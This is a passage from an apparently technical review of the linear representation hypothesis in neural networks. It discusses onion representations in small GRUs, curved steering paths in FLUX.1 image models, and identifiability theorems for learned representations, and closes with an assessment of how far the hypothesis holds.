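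The sequence A, B, A gives 1.16 x(A) + 0.4 x(B). The network outputs the strongest symbol, A, and subtracts x(A) at full scale, leaving 0.16 x(A) + 0.4 x(B). B is now the strongest, and removing it leaves 0.16 x(A), so the network outputs A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must peel off each symbol to reach the next. A symbol has the same direction at every position, so no direction isolates the third symbol.

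To replace a symbol, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the position:

h′ = h + s(position) × (x(new) − x(old))

They learned the vectors and scales from data, with a separate scale for each memory unit. The table shows how often each edit succeeded.

| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
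| Subspace per pair of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks with 48 and 64 units learned only the onion solution, while larger ones used linear subspaces. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the sequence 1% of the time and a small non-linear network 4%, compared with 97% for a probe that peels off the layers in order.

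As a control, the researchers trained networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, since peeling depends on that feedback. Without it, 64-unit networks stored pairs of symbols in linear subspaces, and the same search found them with 95% accuracy. The search method therefore didn't cause the failure in the original networks, and small size alone doesn't force a network to use an onion.

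The onion edit is a form of activation addition. It adds a vector that depends only on the position, the old symbol and the new symbol, and it usually changes only the intended symbol. Steering therefore works in a network that doesn't store the item in a separate direction. It also works in the 1,024-unit networks, which do have separate subspaces, so successful steering doesn't show which kind of storage a network uses.

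The onion representation is partly linear, because the memory is a sum of vectors. But in a linear representation, halving a concept's vector should weaken the concept, whereas here it moves the symbol towards a later position.

The counterexample involves small networks and an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion representation suits reading out a sequence in order but can't serve as general-purpose storage. They suspect, but did not test, that transformers and state-space models such as Mamba could learn similar representations, since language models also have to fit many features into limited space.

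### Curved paths in text-to-image models

Image generators pose a different challenge to linear steering because many visual attributes have visible intermediate stages. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1 for ordered series such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They used the same starting noise for all five pictures in a series and recorded the update that block 18 added to the residual stream at each image patch.

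The intermediate stages did not lie on the straight line between the two ends. The part of the movement off the line was typically more than 0.7 of the whole, and Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the movement lies along the line. But if their measure is a ratio of lengths, the two parts are the perpendicular sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the whole movement, so 0.7 off the line leaves 0.71 along it.

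Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. An encoder e(x) turns the activation into a single number, its position on the curve, and a function γ turns positions back into points in activation space. For each of the 3,072 coordinates, the method learns a separate smooth function of position. To steer by α, it moves along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

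If γ(z) = (z, z²), moving from position 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), while moving from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3). If γ is a straight line with direction w, the formula reduces to adding αw.

The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over concepts. The direction score uses CLIP to measure how well the change in the picture matches the change in the prompt. The Fréchet distance compares steered pictures with ones generated directly from the prompts for all five stages. The last column is the share of the activation changes that the fitted line or curve does not explain.

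| Model | Direction score, line → curve | Fréchet distance | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 62% → 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 49% → 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 54% → 48% |

The line often left the picture unchanged and then jumped to the final stage, while the curve passed through the stages between. KANSteer's gain is clear, but it could come from a more flexible edit as well as from curvature. The baseline adds one fixed vector to every patch, whereas KANSteer's edit depends on each patch's activation, so it can change a patch of hair differently from a patch of wall. In the experiments on erasing Snoopy, adapting the strength to each patch made a large difference even though the direction stayed fixed. Comparing KANSteer with a straight edit that adapts its strength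 in this way would separate the two explanations, but Butt and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Some of their results suggest that curvature isn't the whole cause. For hair curliness, a straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation in the fitted curve, yet the linear baseline's predicted movements had a cosine of only 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.88 for the curve. The best line through the curve should do much better than 0.20, so the baseline may have used a poor line. They also describe human age as close to linear, but age showed one of the largest gains. For middle-aged faces in FLUX.1-dev, the direction score rose from 0.137 to 0.241.

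In another test, they fitted both methods to the first three stages and steered through all five. The curve again did better, with a direction score of 0.110 against 0.050. But beyond the fitted range, every coordinate of γ follows the same base function multiplied by its own constant. The extension is therefore a straight line in activation space, so curvature beyond the fitted range can't explain the advantage.

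A bent path is also compatible with linear representation. Suppose a caterpillar, a chrysalis and a butterfly have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each stage has its own direction, but the chrysalis doesn't lie on the line between the other two. Butt and colleagues similarly write that a concept can be linearly identifiable in a network without being linearly traversable. Their measurements count against treating an ordered attribute as something a single vector controls, but they don't show that the individual stages lack directions.

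*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes the stronger case for curved geometry. Linear steering may match the average of the target's outputs without controlling their spread or shape, whereas steering along the curved geometry moves outputs smoothly from the source distribution to the target's.

### What training can fix about a representation

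If two networks learn the same task, one might expect their activations to match. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, they match up to a linear map. The theorem covers networks that choose among outputs y by comparing a final activation f(x) with a fixed vector g(y):

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

This includes most language models and image classifiers. For any two outputs a and b,

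log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

If two networks assign identical probabilities, the right-hand sides must agree for every input. If each network has M coordinates and M linearly independent differences g(a) − g(b), solving these equations for one activation in terms of the other gives f′(x) = A f(x) for an invertible matrix A. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand coordinates easily has enough differences, but a ten-class classifier with 512 coordinates does not.

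Training can't determine A, because multiplying every activation by A leaves the scores unchanged if the output vectors are adjusted to compensate. For example, the activation (1, 1) and the word vector (3, 2) give a score of 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving that of every word vector gives (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the score is still 5. But the same change turns the perpendicular steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6.

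Angles at this layer therefore can't be compared between models without further assumptions. The existence of a linear probe, whether two vectors are parallel, and the effect of adding a vector (after mapping it through A) do carry over. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one proposed remedy, the causal inner product, which amounts to choosing a particular A before measuring angles. Normalisation also removes much of the freedom to choose A at the layers Murphy and Brostow studied.

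*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to networks of different widths and to those with too few independent differences. In these cases, the linear map covers only the parts of the activation that affect the output, and outside those parts, vectors that are parallel in one network need not be parallel in the other. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in every network with the same output probabilities or in none.

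This helps explain why such properties are common. The difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that for "lucky" and "luckiest", in the part that affects predictions, exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs' probabilities stay proportional in every context. The geometry at the last layer therefore reflects a regularity in the predictions, and ultimately in the text, but it reveals little about how earlier layers compute those predictions.

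Real networks don't have identical outputs, and small differences can matter. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks can come arbitrarily close to perfect training loss while their representations remain far from linearly related. When both networks give the right answer nearly all the probability, the loss hardly depends on how they rank the wrong answers, but that ranking affects how their activations are arranged. They also found such mismatches between image classifiers of similar accuracy. On synthetic data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations.

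Most steering takes place before the last layer, where the original theorem doesn't apply. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved an approximate result for intermediate layers. If two networks have the same outputs, their activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²)

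where 1 + L limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances locally, and c does not depend on L. With L = 0.01 the square root is 0.14, and with L = 0.1 it is already 0.46. The guarantee is useful only if the later layers nearly preserve distances, which Nelson and colleagues say is difficult to test. It permits angles to be comparable in the middle of a network but doesn't establish that they are in any particular language model.

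### The version that survives

If the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features in all neural networks, the small GRUs are a counterexample. Braun defines it more loosely, as covering all or the vast majority of features. A toy task can't refute that version, and nobody has a complete list of a large model's features from which to count the exceptions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. For example, after an arbitrary linear map, a concept still has a direction, but two concepts that were perpendicular may no longer be.

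Defenders of linear representation can point to how widely simple vectors work. Mean-difference vectors, computed without reference to the output, steer Mamba, image generators and vision-language models as well as text-only transformers. Linear maps fitted to unlabelled text can transfer a refusal vector between model families without weakening its effect. These methods would be unlikely to work so often if activations had no approximately linear structure. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) relies only on the claim that this structure is stable and widespread enough for reliable intervention. "Reliable" is still an overstatement, because steering often has the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

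The critics' best argument is that the field mostly uses tools that can find only linear structure. Mean differences, linear probes and sparse autoencoders all return directions, regardless of how the network represents information. In the small GRUs, researchers found the nonlinear onion representation only because every linear search had failed on a task simple enough to understand completely. In a large model, they would probably have stopped searching once they found a vector that partly worked. Lee and colleagues also note that developers keep replacing the models being studied, whereas physicists gather evidence about one universe.

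The evidence supports a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. For many concepts, a given model and layer has a direction that changes behaviour predictably over a limited range of strengths and inputs. The separate claim that the network stores the concept only along that direction needs evidence that the relevant information is absent elsewhere. Steering alone can't supply that evidence, and neither can probes, because the directions that are best for detecting a concept often differ from those that are best for steering it.
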